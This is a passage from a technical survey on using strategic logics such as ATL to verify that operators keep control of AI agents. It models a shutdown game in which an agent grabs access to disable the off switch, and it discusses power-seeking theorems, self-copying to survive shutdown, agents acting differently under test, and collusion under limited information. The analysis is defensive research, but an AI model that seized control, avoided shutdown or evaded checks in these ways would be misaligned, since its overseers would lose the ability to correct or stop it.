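Wang also proves that if a coalition is fully unable to settle either a narrow condition or a broader one that the narrow one implies, then it is fully unable to settle any condition between them. For example, if an agent cannot settle either whether all three servers are off or whether at least one is off, then it cannot settle whether at least two are off, so that condition needs no separate check.

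### Transferring and delegating control

Effectivity describes what players can force but not where their power comes from. *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control* (van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge, 2010) models power as control over variables. Each true-or-false variable belongs to exactly one agent, who can set it either way. In Wang's terms, the owner has full control over the variable and everyone else is fully unable to determine its value.

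The formula ◇_C φ means that coalition C can make φ true by changing its own variables while all others stay the same. This is weaker than enforcement in ATL, which requires C to be able to ensure φ whatever the other agents do. The dual formula □_C φ means that φ stays true whatever C does, again assuming that nobody else acts. Enforcement can be expressed by combining the two as ◇_C □_D φ, where D contains all agents outside C.

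Their logic, DCL-PC, adds programs that transfer control. The simplest program, i ⇝ₚ j, means that agent i gives variable p to agent j. It can run only if i controls p, and it leaves the value of p unchanged. As *DL-PA and DCL-PC* (2014) explains, control is exclusive, so the giver loses what it transfers. Suppose that the variable *on* is true while a system is running, and that the operator controls it. Then this formula is true:

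[operator ⇝ₒₙ agent] □_operator on

After the transfer, the operator can no longer switch the system off by itself and gets the switch back only if the agent returns it.

Programs can also include sequences, choices, tests and loops. Van der Hoek and colleagues give a formula meaning that i can hand over its variables one at a time until j can achieve φ. An operator could use a similar formula to check whether it can give an agent enough control to do a task and still be able to shut the agent down. Model checking and satisfiability are both PSPACE-complete, as they are in the logic without transfers.

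Van der Hoek and colleagues distinguish first-order control, the ability to set variables, from second-order control, the ability to give other agents control of variables. An operator who decides which permissions an agent receives has second-order control. In DCL-PC, an agent can only give away variables it already controls, so the logic is better suited to describing delegation than to describing an agent that seizes control, as the agent does with *grab*.

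Delegation can also mean dividing a player's power. Guelev (2014), in *Refining and Delegating Strategic Ability in ATL*, adds an operator to ATL that replaces one player with several sub-agents, who together have exactly the power of the original player. Suppose that an operator can unlock a door and an agent cannot. The following formula means that the operator could hand over this ability as a separate key:

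⟨operator ⊑ rest, key⟩(¬⟨⟨rest⟩⟩X unlock ∧ ⟨⟨agent, key⟩⟩X unlock)

Here *rest* is the operator without the key. It cannot unlock the door, but the agent can once it has the key. In DCL-PC the giver and the receiver both remain in the game, whereas Guelev's logical operator replaces the original player with the sub-agents. Guelev proves that model checking is decidable if no such division occurs inside the formula describing the result of another.

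Guelev also shows that, as long as φ is not inevitable, a player who can force φ can divide this power among sub-agents so that forcing φ takes all of them together, or so that any majority can do it. An operator could divide control of the off switch among several officials in this way. If all of them have to agree, one compromised official can keep the system running. A majority rule avoids that problem, but fewer officials are then needed to switch the system off.

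*I Would If I Could* (2026) extends ATL with operators that grant actions to agents or revoke them. A formula can then include the designer's decision to delete *grab*. At s0, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off holds after *grab* is revoked from the agent. Granting an action, unlike transferring a variable, need not take anything away from another player. However, the update is specified in the formula rather than made by a move in the game. In the original shutdown game, the operator can lose its off switch because the agent itself chooses *grab*.

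## Stating that an agent gains or seeks power

We can say that an agent gains an option if it cannot enforce some outcome now but can enforce it later. This definition also covers cases where the operator loses an option and the agent gains no real choice. In the shutdown game, ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩G ¬off is false at s0, where the operator can stop the system, and true at s2, which the game reaches if the agent grabs access while the operator waits. The agent has no decisions left at s2, and the formula is true there because G ¬off is inevitable.

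We can give the agent power to gain by adding one choice to the game. At s3, the agent now chooses between *comply* and *ignore* at every step. If it complies while the operator stops, play goes to s4. Otherwise play stays at s3. The agent can now enforce G ¬off at s2 and s3 by ignoring the operator, and G ¬off is no longer inevitable there. The formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩G ¬off ∧ ¬⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ¬off is false at s0 and true at s2, so the agent gains this power in going from s0 to s2.

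### Gaining one option

For a goal φ, the agent gains the option of enforcing φ on a run that satisfies:

¬⟨⟨agent⟩⟩φ ∧ F⟨⟨agent⟩⟩φ

To express that such a run exists, we put ⟨⟨agent, operator⟩⟩ in front of F. This gives an ordinary ATL formula, which is true at s0 when φ is G ¬off. If we use ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩ instead, the formula means that the agent can guarantee that it gains the option. This is false at s0 because the operator may stop the system before the agent has access.

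If φ has the form Fψ, an agent that cannot already enforce φ cannot, in any game, force play to a state from which it can. If it could, it could follow one strategy until it reached that state and another from then on, and the combination would enforce Fψ from the start. The same argument works for G ¬off if a system that is off stays off. When an agent does gain a new option of this kind, some other behaviour by the other players would have prevented the gain, as stopping at s0 would have done.

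Almost any movement, however, changes which goals about the next step an agent can enforce. For example, an agent that walks up to a door can then open it in the next step without anyone else's cooperation. A test based on X, the "next" operator, would therefore constantly report gains in power.

A designer can use ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G¬⟨⟨agent⟩⟩G ¬off to require that the agent never be able to avoid shutdown forever. This is weaker than requiring that the operator always be able to force shutdown, because in a game that is not determined, the operator could lose that ability without the agent gaining the ability to avoid shutdown forever.

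### Gaining power in general

An agent has more power at a later state if it can enforce every outcome it could enforce before and at least one more. ATL has no quantifier over outcomes, so a formula for this comparison has to list each one. If an outcome is a set of states for play to reach, a game with n states has 2ⁿ possible outcomes. The shutdown game has five states and therefore 32 possible outcomes, while a game with thirty states has more than a billion.

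For the extended shutdown game, we can still work out the whole list by hand:

| State | Smallest sets the agent can force play to reach | Number of sets in total |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | {s0}, {s1, s4}, {s2, s4}, {s3, s4} | 23 |
| s1 | {s1} | 16 |
| s2 | {s2}, {s3} | 24 |
| s3 | {s3} | 16 |
| s4 | {s4} | 16 |

When play moves from s0 to s2, the agent gains {s3} but loses {s1, s4}. When play moves from s0 to s1, it gains {s1} but loses {s2, s4}. Neither move gives the agent more power in the sense just defined, because the agent loses something in each case.

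Counting the sets doesn't help. The count rises from 23 to 24 when the agent reaches s2, then falls to 16 one step later, although the agent has given nothing up. The count is high at s2 only because play from there must pass through two different states. Numerical measures need extra conditions to avoid this. For example, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) allows only goals whose states cannot be reached from one another.

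In practice a designer has to choose a short list of outcomes. With k outcomes, k ATL checks label each state with the outcomes that the agent can enforce there, and a simple program can compare the labels of any two states. Putting the comparison into one formula is harder, because the part after F describes the later state and cannot refer back to the labels of the earlier one. A direct formula needs a separate case for each of the 2ᵏ combinations of outcomes that the agent might be able to enforce at the start.

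### Power as a larger choice of lotteries

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) also defines power by inclusion, but for a single agent that faces chance instead of opponents. The agent moves through a finite decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance. Each strategy gives a lottery, a probability distribution over final outcomes. One position gives more power than another if it offers all the other position's lotteries and at least one more.

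Tarsney then asks whether an agent with unknown goals would choose the more powerful position. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random from a distribution. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, leave out no range of utility functions, and give probability zero to complete indifference. Such an agent is more likely to choose the position with more lotteries, because the larger set always contains the best lottery of the smaller set and, for some utility functions, a better one. If the smaller set lies in the interior of the larger one, the agent chooses the more powerful position with probability 1. It will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach that position.

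To apply this definition to the extended shutdown game, we have to make an assumption about the operator's behaviour. Suppose the operator waits at s0 but is sure to stop later, and outcomes record only whether the system ends up on or off. An agent that has grabbed access can then end up off by complying or on by ignoring, so it has more power than an agent that has worked, which will end up off. If the operator never stops, both agents stay on, and grabbing adds nothing. An ATL formula has the same truth value under either assumption, because an agent can enforce an outcome only if it can guarantee it whatever the operator does.

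The comparison also depends on how finely we describe outcomes. If the descriptions record whether the agent took access, neither position includes all of the other's lotteries, because an agent that has taken access can no longer end up switched off without having taken it. Tarsney accepts that most real choices rule something out and that inclusion will therefore rarely rank them.

A looser definition can't fully solve this problem. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all positions predicts the choices of every such random agent. In the proof, an agent faces three possible outcomes and can either rule one out, leaving the other two equally likely, or raise one to a probability of 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent with utility 1 for two outcomes and 0 for the third gets an expected utility of 1 from ruling out the bad outcome and at most 4/5 from the alternative. An agent with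 utility 1 for only one outcome gets at most 1/2 from ruling one out and 3/5 from raising its favourite. We can't say which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

The two definitions also differ on whether one player's power limits another's. In Tarsney's example, some friends order a pizza, and each would accept any topping another suggested. Under Tarsney's definition, each friend has absolute power over the order, given how the others will behave. In ATL, none of them can enforce a topping, because the others could object. More generally, two players can never both be able to enforce incompatible outcomes. ATL is therefore better for determining whether an agent's power limits the operator's, and Tarsney's definition is better for predicting which option an agent would choose.

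### Checking the policy an agent follows

The formula ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩G⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off is true at s0 because the agent could work, even if its actual policy is to grab. To check a particular policy, we can use two steps:

1. In the full game, find the states where ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off is true and label them *can-stop*.
2. Delete every move that the policy never makes, keep the labels, and check ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G can-stop on what remains.

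The second step only has to search for a reachable state without a label. In both versions of the shutdown game, the labelled states are s0, s1 and s4. If the policy is always to work, play from s0 can reach only s1 and s4, so it passes. If the policy is to grab, play can reach s2, which has no label, so it fails.

The labels must be computed before any moves are deleted. Consider a policy in the extended game that grabs access and then always complies. It fails the two-step check because the agent could ignore the operator at s3. But if we delete *ignore* first, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off becomes true at s2 and s3, and the policy passes. The check would then miss what it should detect, which is that the off switch depends on the agent's continued cooperation. Deleting moves first would also leave the agent with one move in each state, so it could enforce only what was inevitable, and no policy could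 ever gain power.

In the strategy logic of Mogavero and colleagues, we can leave the policy as a free variable x, which stands for whichever policy we want to check:

∀y(agent, x)(operator, y)G ∃u∀v(operator, u)(agent, v)F off

The first pair of bindings makes the agent follow x while the operator does anything. In the inner part, the new binding (agent, v) releases the agent from x, so the operator's strategy u has to work against every agent strategy. If we remove ∀v and (agent, v), the agent stays bound to x, and we get the mistaken version, which a strategy of grabbing and complying satisfies. Putting ∃x in front of the original formula gives the ATL formula for the existence of a safe policy.

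The two-step check follows directly from the definitions. It is not a published result about AI agents, but an existing logic, ATL with explicit strategies (ATLES), has formulas of the same form. They mean "if these players keep to these named strategies, coalition A can enforce φ". *The Alternating-Time μ-Calculus With Disjunctive Explicit Strategies* (Humml, Schröder and Pattinson, 2023) describes and extends this logic. Commitments in ATLES are revocable, so we can commit the agent to its policy in the outer formula and release it in the inner formula, ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off. For memoryless strategies, model checking is P-complete if the model specifies what each named strategy does, and NP-complete if the checker has to find suitable strategies for the names.

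Strategies are also revocable in ordinary ATL, but *Alternating-time Temporal Logics with Irrevocable Strategies*, by Ågotnes, Goranko and Jamroga, studies variants in which players remain bound to their strategies. Under that rule, the agent could satisfy G⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off by grabbing and then complying. Irrevocable strategies suit questions about a player that cannot change course, such as a program that nobody can modify. The revocable reading is safer for an agent that might later behave differently.

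Deleting moves from game states cannot represent some policies with memory. For example, an agent might work properly on the first hundred tasks and grab access on the next one, making different moves in the same state at different times. To represent such a policy, we pair each game state with a state of the policy's memory, as in the product construction for ATL*, and delete moves from the pairs.

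We may also know only which moves a policy might make. Humml and colleagues handle this with disjunctive commitments, which let a player choose again at every step from several named moves. If the commitment includes every move the policy might make and the check succeeds, the result holds for every policy that uses only those moves. A failed check may be a false alarm, because the dangerous run might combine moves from two policies that are each safe.

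### Power that the task needs

A policy that fails the check may gain power by accident, because the task requires it, or because the agent seeks power. We can test whether the task requires it by looking for another policy that finishes the task without gaining power.

The task has to be something the agent can achieve even if the operator intervenes. In the shutdown game, F done ∨ F off, or "finish unless switched off", is a suitable version. Working and grabbing both achieve it. The comparison is then a single ATL* formula:

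⟨⟨agent⟩⟩((F done ∨ F off) ∧ G can-stop)

The formula is true at s0, because an agent that chooses *work* finishes the task unless the operator stops it, and the operator always keeps the off switch. An agent that grabs therefore gains more power than the task needs. If the designer deletes *work*, the formula becomes false, since the agent can now do the task only by taking access. The operator then has to decide whether the task is worth letting the agent take that access.

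With several powers on the list, we have to compare whole sets of them. Suppose a task requires a file that the agent can get with either an administrator's password or a colleague's account. Testing each power separately would suggest that the agent needs neither, because either is enough on its own, but every policy that finishes the task gains at least one. A better rule is that a policy gains too much if another policy finishes the task and gains a strictly smaller set of powers. Under this rule, the agent may take either the password or the account, but not both.

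The result also depends on how the designer states the task. Working completes the task in one step, while grabbing takes two. If grabbing were faster, a tight deadline could make access necessary. A demanding enough task can justify almost any amount of power, so the task specification needs as much scrutiny as the agent.

No such comparison shows the agent's motive. Three agents might all grab access at s0, one because it has misread its instructions, one to avoid being switched off, and one because it wants access for its own sake. They follow the same strategy in the same game, so every formula of ATL, ATL* or strategy logic has the same truth value for all three.

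To tell an agent that wants to stay on from one that wants access for its own sake, we would need to see what they do in other games. For example, we could change the game so that stopping works at s3 whatever the agent does. The first agent would no longer have a reason to grab access, but the second still would. A model checker can confirm that the change removes the first agent's incentive. We would still have to infer an agent's motive from its choices, and we could be wrong. An agent might also notice that it is in a test and behave differently.

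In an essay on when AI systems seek power, Joe Carlsmith describes an agent as comparing its best way of seeking power with its best alternative. Its choice depends on how much it values the power, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, what it would have to do along the way, and how satisfied it is with the alternative. An employee who could hack the payroll system may refrain because the job pays well, because getting caught would be costly, or because stealing is wrong. Carlsmith distinguishes controlling an agent's options from controlling its motivations, and ATL can help with the first by showing which options remain.

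### Do power-seeking theorems fill the gap?

Several theorems aim to show that agents will tend to seek power whatever their goals. The best known is by Alexander Turner and colleagues, from 2021. Their agent moves between finitely many states and gets a reward for each state it visits, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1. They define the power of a state s as:

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

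Here V*(s) is the total discounted reward the best policy can get from s, R(s) is the reward at s, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence, and the factor in front keeps the value finite as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues prove that if one state offers a copy of another state's options, possibly with different labels, the first state has at least as much power as the second for most reward functions. "Most" means most ways of distributing the same rewards among the states. Shutdown is typically a single state that leads only back to itself, so avoiding it is better under most of these distributions.

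Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this falls far short of showing that AI agents will disempower humanity. Thorstad separates three claims:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many agents are likely to pursue power.
- Many agents are likely to pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity.

An agent may not seek power even when power would be useful to it. Money would help most people achieve their goals, but few would rob a bank to get it, even if they could get away with it. A formula such as ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩G ¬off shows only that the agent can avoid ever being switched off, not that doing so would help it achieve its goals or that it will try. The two-step check does concern what an agent pursues, but only for one policy at a time.

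One of Thorstad's objections is that the theorem uses the wrong notion of power. An agent has power in Turner's sense if it is well placed to achieve its own goals, which might be goals such as saving the whales. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad adds that such an agent could seek power by shutting itself down, if it valued shutdown most. A definition based on listed outcomes avoids this objection, because an operator who can no longer enforce F off has lost control whatever the agent wants. Showing that this loss would be catastrophic requires a separate argument.

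Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions. An agent that assigns a value of 3 to shutdown and at most 2 to every other state will shut itself down. Most ways of shuffling those values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. Similarly, Thorstad notes, a decent person is unlikely to harm an old lady even though there are more ways to harm her than to help her across the street. The shuffled values matter only if training could easily have produced them, and the theorem doesn't model training.

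Defenders of the theorems have partial answers. Thorstad (2024) objects that the theorems rely on a simple model of reinforcement learning, which may not fit sophisticated agents. Tarsney's results don't assume that model's discounted rewards, although they do assume that agents maximise expected utility. A 2022 theorem by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extends the original result beyond optimal policies. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), it covers a broad class of decision-makers that can be given different goals. But none of this shows that training picks goals even roughly at random. Tarsney doesn't claim that it does, and *The Veto Variable* reports that Turner has warned against drawing conclusions about trained policies from optimal ones.

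Carlsmith's essay gives a stronger reply to the bank robbery example. A person's scruples and fear of getting caught matter because there are few ways to rob a bank, and most of them are risky and wrong. If an AI agent could take over very easily and in many ways, it could probably find one that its scruples allowed. Even a slight preference for having more power might then be enough to make it take over. Carlsmith doesn't think AI agents will necessarily be in this position, and argues that we should try to avoid it. The reply makes the agent's options central again, which a model checker can examine.

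Thorstad's case for optimism also relies partly on a language model's answer. When asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, GPT-4o refused and gave good moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understands the objection, but it is weak evidence about the model's policy when it acts as an agent, which the two-step check depends on.

### Who chooses the outcomes

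Thorstad's Dreamland example shows what can go wrong if nobody chooses. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can move around freely but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, Turner's theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Thorstad argues that either agents would enter Dreamland, which gives us an easy way to make them harmless, or they would see that its states are much the same, in which case counting states is a poor guide to their behaviour.

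The same problem affects the general definition of gaining power. An agent in Dreamland can force play to reach any of a huge number of sets of states, so it looks very powerful if the list of outcomes includes all 2ⁿ of them. It has no power if the list contains only "the operator cannot switch the system off" and "the agent controls the operator's accounts". The second result is more sensible, but it depends on the designer's judgement about which outcomes matter.

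A full list, which would forbid gaining any power, would also rule out every useful policy. In the shutdown game, an agent that works gains {s1}, the set containing only the state where the task is done without access. The list therefore has to be selective, and the logic provides no basis for choosing what to include.

An incomplete list is much easier to repair if the model can represent the missing outcome. Suppose the designer lists *off* but forgets that the agent might copy itself to another machine. If the model has a proposition *copied*, a reviewer can add ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F copied to the list and check it. If a system with a hidden copy and one without are the same state in the model, no formula can express the difference. The agent would then pass every check even if it had gained the power to survive a shutdown. To find the omission, someone has to compare the model with the real system.

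Who writes the list matters for the same reason. Developers know the system best, but they may overlook harms to other people or have reasons to keep the list short. Operators, security reviewers and the people the system affects would each add different outcomes. Each added outcome requires only one more check, so when people disagree about what to include, there is good reason to include more. Disagreement about which gains to forbid is harder to settle, because forbidding more gains may rule out useful policies.

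A designer who protects what people can do, as well as restricting the agent, needs to foresee fewer harms. Thorstad's 2024 paper cites Adam Bales's distinction between three kinds of disempowerment: an AI might hold illegitimate power over people, leave them unable to build a flourishing life, or take away their influence over important decisions. The third is the easiest to express in ATL, as a requirement that people can always enforce certain decisions. An operator who keeps a working off switch can respond to many harms that nobody listed. But the switch cannot undo a harm that has already happened, such as a leaked password, so the designer still needs to list irreversible outcomes.

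## What players know and remember

The checks so far assume that every player sees the whole game state. In practice, an operator may not see which files an agent has opened, and an agent may not know whether anyone is watching it. A player who sees only part of the state may be unable to win even when a winning strategy exists.

### A vault with an unknown code

Jamroga explains the problem with an example by Pierre-Yves Schobbens. Every morning, a guard sets the code of a vault to 0 or 1. Later in the day, a robber enters a digit without knowing the code.

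| State | What happens next |
|---|---|
| v0, morning | the guard sets 0, leading to v1, or 1, leading to v2 |
| v1, code is 0 | trying 0 leads to v3; trying 1 leads to v4 |
| v2, code is 1 | trying 1 leads to v3; trying 0 leads to v4 |
| v3, vault open | v3 for ever |
| v4, alarm | v4 for ever |

Under the definitions used so far, ⟨⟨robber⟩⟩F open is true at v0, because the strategy "try 0 at v1 and 1 at v2" works whatever the guard does. But v1 and v2 look the same to the robber, who therefore cannot follow this strategy.

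To solve the problem, we have to change which strategies count. Adding an operator for "the robber knows that" doesn't solve it. In the morning the robber knows that the game is at v0, where the formula is true, so the robber also "knows" that it can open the vault.

### Uniform strategies

We record what player a can see by adding a relation ~ₐ to the game, where q ~ₐ q′ means that a cannot tell state q from state q′. The relation divides the states into groups that look alike to a. Player a must have the same moves available in every state of a group, because otherwise a could use the available moves to tell the states apart.

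A uniform strategy prescribes the same move in situations the player cannot tell apart. What this requires depends on the player's memory:

- A memoryless strategy is uniform if it gives the same move at q and q′ whenever q ~ₐ q′.
- A strategy with perfect recall is uniform if it gives the same move after any two histories that look alike. Two histories look alike if they have the same length and their states look alike at every step, so a player with perfect recall can always count the steps.

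Each coalition member's strategy has to be uniform for that member. The definition doesn't assume that members tell each other what they see.

The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is now true at q if A has a uniform joint strategy that makes φ hold on every run starting from q or from any state that some member of A cannot tell from q. The extra starting states ensure that each member knows the strategy will work.

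At v0, the robber's uniform strategies amount to always trying 0 or always trying 1. Each fails against one of the two codes, so ⟨⟨robber⟩⟩F open is false.

The same restriction affects the two robots on the circular track, where robot 1 could keep the carriage away from position 1 by waiting at position 0 and pushing at position 2. Bulling and colleagues describe a version where robot 1 sees only the colour of the floor, which is the same at positions 0 and 2. That strategy is no longer uniform, and robot 1 alone cannot keep the carriage away from position 1.

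Uniformity is a condition on pairs of histories, so we cannot check it one run at a time. Computer scientists call properties that compare several runs hyperproperties. *Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (2025) establishes the first formal connection between hyperproperties and imperfect information in strategy logic.

### Knowing that and knowing how

Suppose the guard has set the code to 0, so the game is at v1. The uniform strategy "always try 0" would open the vault. The robber even knows that some uniform strategy would work, because there is one for each code, but doesn't know which one to use. Jamroga distinguishes four levels of ability:

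| Level of ability | Robber at v0 | Robber at v1 |
|---|---|---|
| Some strategy wins, uniform or not | yes | yes |
| Some uniform strategy wins | no | yes |
| The player knows that some uniform strategy wins | no | yes |
| The player knows of a particular uniform strategy that it wins | no | no |

Standard ATL expresses the weakest level, and the new definition expresses the strongest. Jamroga compares the last two rows to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. The AI researcher Robert Moore expressed a similar difference through the order of quantifiers. You can know that somebody is a murderer without there being a particular person you know to be a murderer.

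An operator we rely on needs the strongest level, because a strategy the operator cannot identify is useless in an emergency. The weaker levels also matter for an agent we want to contain. At v1, for example, the robber might guess the code or learn it from an accomplice.

For a coalition, "knows" can mean several things. The definition above requires every member to know that the joint strategy works. Jamroga also considers cases where one member recognises the strategy and leads the others, or where the members can identify it only by pooling what they know.

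### What memory adds

Memory can affect what a coalition can enforce in ATL under imperfect information, but not under perfect information. In another of Jamroga's examples, a patient has one of two diseases that have the same symptoms but need different treatments. The doctor can order a blood test that shows which disease it is. After the test, play returns to its previous state.

A doctor with perfect recall can order the test, remember the result and choose the right treatment. To a memoryless doctor, the same two states look alike before and after the test, so the doctor has to make the same move again. That means either ordering tests forever or choosing a treatment blindly, and neither is sure to cure the patient.

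Memory also helps the robots on the circular track. In Bulling and colleagues' version, robot 2 sees only the texture of the floor, which is the same at positions 0 and 1. The two robots together can bring the carriage to any chosen position and keep it there if they have perfect recall, but not if they have no memory. With perfect recall, one pushes for three steps while the other waits, after which both know where the carriage is.

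These examples break the equivalence that the ATL algorithm relies on:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ ↔ φ ∨ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩Fφ

For the memoryless doctor, the right-hand side is true but the left-hand side is false. After ordering the test, the doctor sees the result and can identify a winning strategy, but no single memoryless strategy covers both the test and the treatment.

The opposite can happen when a player forgets something. Jamroga describes a man drinking in a pub who knows that he will get home to his wife, but who by the end of the evening will no longer be sure that she hasn't left him. The left-hand side is true at the start, but the right-hand side is false because one step later he no longer knows that he will get home to her.

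### The cost of checking

Without this equivalence, a checker cannot build a strategy one state at a time. A move chosen at one state also fixes the move at every state that looks the same, which may be in a distant part of the game. For memoryless strategies, Bulling and colleagues give a method that handles the strategy as a whole:

1. Guess a uniform strategy for the coalition.
2. Delete every transition that the strategy never uses.
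3. Use the ordinary CTL algorithm to check whether the goal holds on every remaining run.

The checker handles nested formulas from the inside out, as before. In *I Would If I Could*, formulas can grant or revoke moves. Such an update may change which strategies exist, so the checker has to work out its effect before guessing a strategy.

Without a lucky guess, a computer may have to try many strategies, because their number grows exponentially with the number of states the player can tell apart.

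Schobbens showed that the problem is NP-hard even with one player and a single F. The proof turns a Boolean formula such as (x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ x₄) ∧ (x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₄) into a game. The player goes through the two clauses in order and declares each variable true or false when it comes up. Play moves to the next clause as soon as a declaration makes the current one true, and the player loses if no declaration does.

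The player cannot distinguish between states where it chooses a value for the same variable, so a uniform memoryless strategy must give x₁ the same value in both clauses. The player can therefore enforce F win exactly when some choice of values makes the whole formula true. No known algorithm decides whether such a choice exists in polynomial time for every Boolean formula.

Jamroga gives the following results for games that list every transition:

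| Information and memory | ATL | ATL* |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information, memoryless | P-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Perfect information, perfect recall | P-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Imperfect information, memoryless | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Imperfect information, perfect recall | undecidable | undecidable |

Problems in Δ₂ᴾ can be solved in polynomial time with a subroutine that instantly answers NP questions.

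If formulas may use only X, memory doesn't matter. Checking them takes polynomial time for coalitions of one or two players and is NP-hard for three or more. Bulling and colleagues originally gave a polynomial bound for coalitions of every size, but later published a correction.

Describing a system component by component can change which kind of ATL checking is harder. Jamroga reports that checking is then EXPTIME-complete under perfect information but only PSPACE-complete for memoryless players with imperfect information. One reason is that there are far fewer uniform strategies to consider. The results depend on the exact form of description, and *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) corrects an earlier claim by Huang, Chen and Su that one such problem is NEXP-complete.

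### Why perfect recall makes the problem undecidable

No algorithm can decide, for every finite game, whether a coalition with imperfect information and perfect recall can enforce an ATL goal. Alur and colleagues stated this in 2002, citing a personal communication from Mihalis Yannakakis. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) contains the first full published proof.

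Dima and Ţiplea's proof uses Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of a computer with a tape divided into cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time. They show how to turn any Turing machine into a finite three-player game in which players 1 and 2 can enforce G ok exactly when the machine runs forever. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine ever halts, so no algorithm can decide this formula for every game.

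The tape can grow without limit, so a state of a finite game cannot record all of it. Instead, each run follows one piece of the tape, either a cell or the boundary between two neighbouring cells, and Player 3's choices determine which piece. To read the whole tape at a given moment, we have to look at all the runs together.

When the head moves, information has to pass from one run to another. The players' limited sight makes this happen. Suppose the head is on cell 5 and should move right:

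1. In the run for cell 5, player 1 has to announce the machine's next step. Any other move leads to an error state, where *ok* is false.
2. Player 1 cannot tell this run from the run for the boundary between cells 5 and 6, so a uniform strategy makes the same announcement there.
3. In the boundary run, player 2 then has to repeat the announcement to avoid the error state.
4. Player 2 cannot tell the boundary run from the run for cell 6, so the announcement also occurs there, and the head arrives at cell 6.

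When the head moves left, players 1 and 2 swap roles. They can avoid the error state forever only if they simulate the machine correctly in all runs at once. If the machine halts, there is no next step to announce, and some run reaches the error state.

The proof uses ordinary strategies in which each player counts the steps and works out what the machine should be doing. Dima and Ţiplea conclude that the crucial elements are the two relations describing what the players cannot tell apart, which overlap so that information can pass along the tape.

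### Cases that remain decidable

The proof needs two cooperating players who each miss something the other sees. Alur and colleagues show that the problem is EXPTIME-complete for turn-based games when each coalition has only one player. A checker can track the set of states the player considers possible. For the doctor, this set contains both diseases before the test and only one after it. The game played on these sets has perfect information, but a game with n states can produce up to 2ⁿ − 1 of them.

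If the members of a coalition share everything they see throughout the game, the coalition is, as Jamroga puts it, a single agent in disguise, so the same approach works. An example would be several copies of an AI model that read and write one complete shared log.

Model checking is decidable even when coalition members don't share all their information, as long as the players' information forms a hierarchy. This means the players can be ordered so that each sees at least as much as the next. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) prove this result in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*. A chain of AI agents could fit this pattern if each supervisor sees everything its subordinates see, but two agents that each see something the other doesn't would not.

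### What a perfect-information check still proves

Ignorance only removes strategies. Every uniform strategy is also a strategy in the original sense, and a player with limited sight may have to win from more starting states. For a goal φ without further coalition formulas, this has two consequences:

- If a check under perfect information shows that the agent cannot force φ, an agent that sees less cannot force it either.
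- If a check under perfect information shows that the operator can force φ, a real operator may still be unable to.

We can therefore rule out collusion in some cases without solving an undecidable problem. If a group of agents cannot force a bad outcome when they all see everything, they cannot force it with less information. The ordinary ATL algorithm can check the case where they see everything.

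A check can give the wrong result if it relies on information the operator lacks. Suppose an agent submits a change to a program, which may be safe or harmful, and the operator approves or rejects it. Let *right* mean that the operator has approved a safe change or rejected a harmful one. Under perfect information, the formula ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F right is true. If safe and harmful changes look the same, the formula is false because the operator, like the robber, cannot tell which choice will succeed.

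The operator can still prevent harm by rejecting every change. A strategy that always makes the same move needs no information, so the operator can use it however little they observe. Likewise, in the original shutdown game, the operator can still enforce F off at s0 by always stopping. A designer can look for such strategies before considering what the operator sees.

An agent with limited sight can also do harm. *Fixpoint Approximation of Strategic Abilities under Imperfect Information* (Jamroga, Knapik and Kurpiewski, 2016) describes a coercer who cannot watch a voter inside a polling station. The voter may hand over proof of the vote afterwards. The coercer can still ensure that the voter either obeys or is punished, by punishing anyone who doesn't prove that they voted as instructed.

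### What the other players know

The new definition restricts only the players named in the coalition. All others may behave in any way, as if they saw and remembered everything. Zhang, Song and Chen (2018), in *Making Agents' Abilities Explicit*, object that this can make a coalition look weaker than it is. In their example, some self-driving cars try to achieve a goal together, and every car has limited sight and memory. A check that finds the coalition can enforce its goal is reliable, but a check may fail because the cars outside it were assumed to have too much power.

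Zhang and colleagues instead fix what each player can observe and remember in the model, regardless of the formula being checked. This can also affect results about what an agent cannot do. For example, an agent might be able to force more outcomes against a memoryless operator than against one whose behavior is unrestricted. For a single goal, this difference disappears if the operator has perfect recall, because the operator can reproduce any sequence of its own moves by counting steps.

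### Nested formulas

When a formula mentions several abilities, errors can point in different directions. The following table shows when a check under perfect information gives a reliable answer for players with limited sight:

| Formula | If the check gives "true" | If the check gives "false" |
|---|---|---|
| ¬⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F access | reliable | may be a false alarm |
| ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off | may be too optimistic | reliable |
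| ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩G¬⟨⟨agent⟩⟩G ¬off | unreliable | unreliable |

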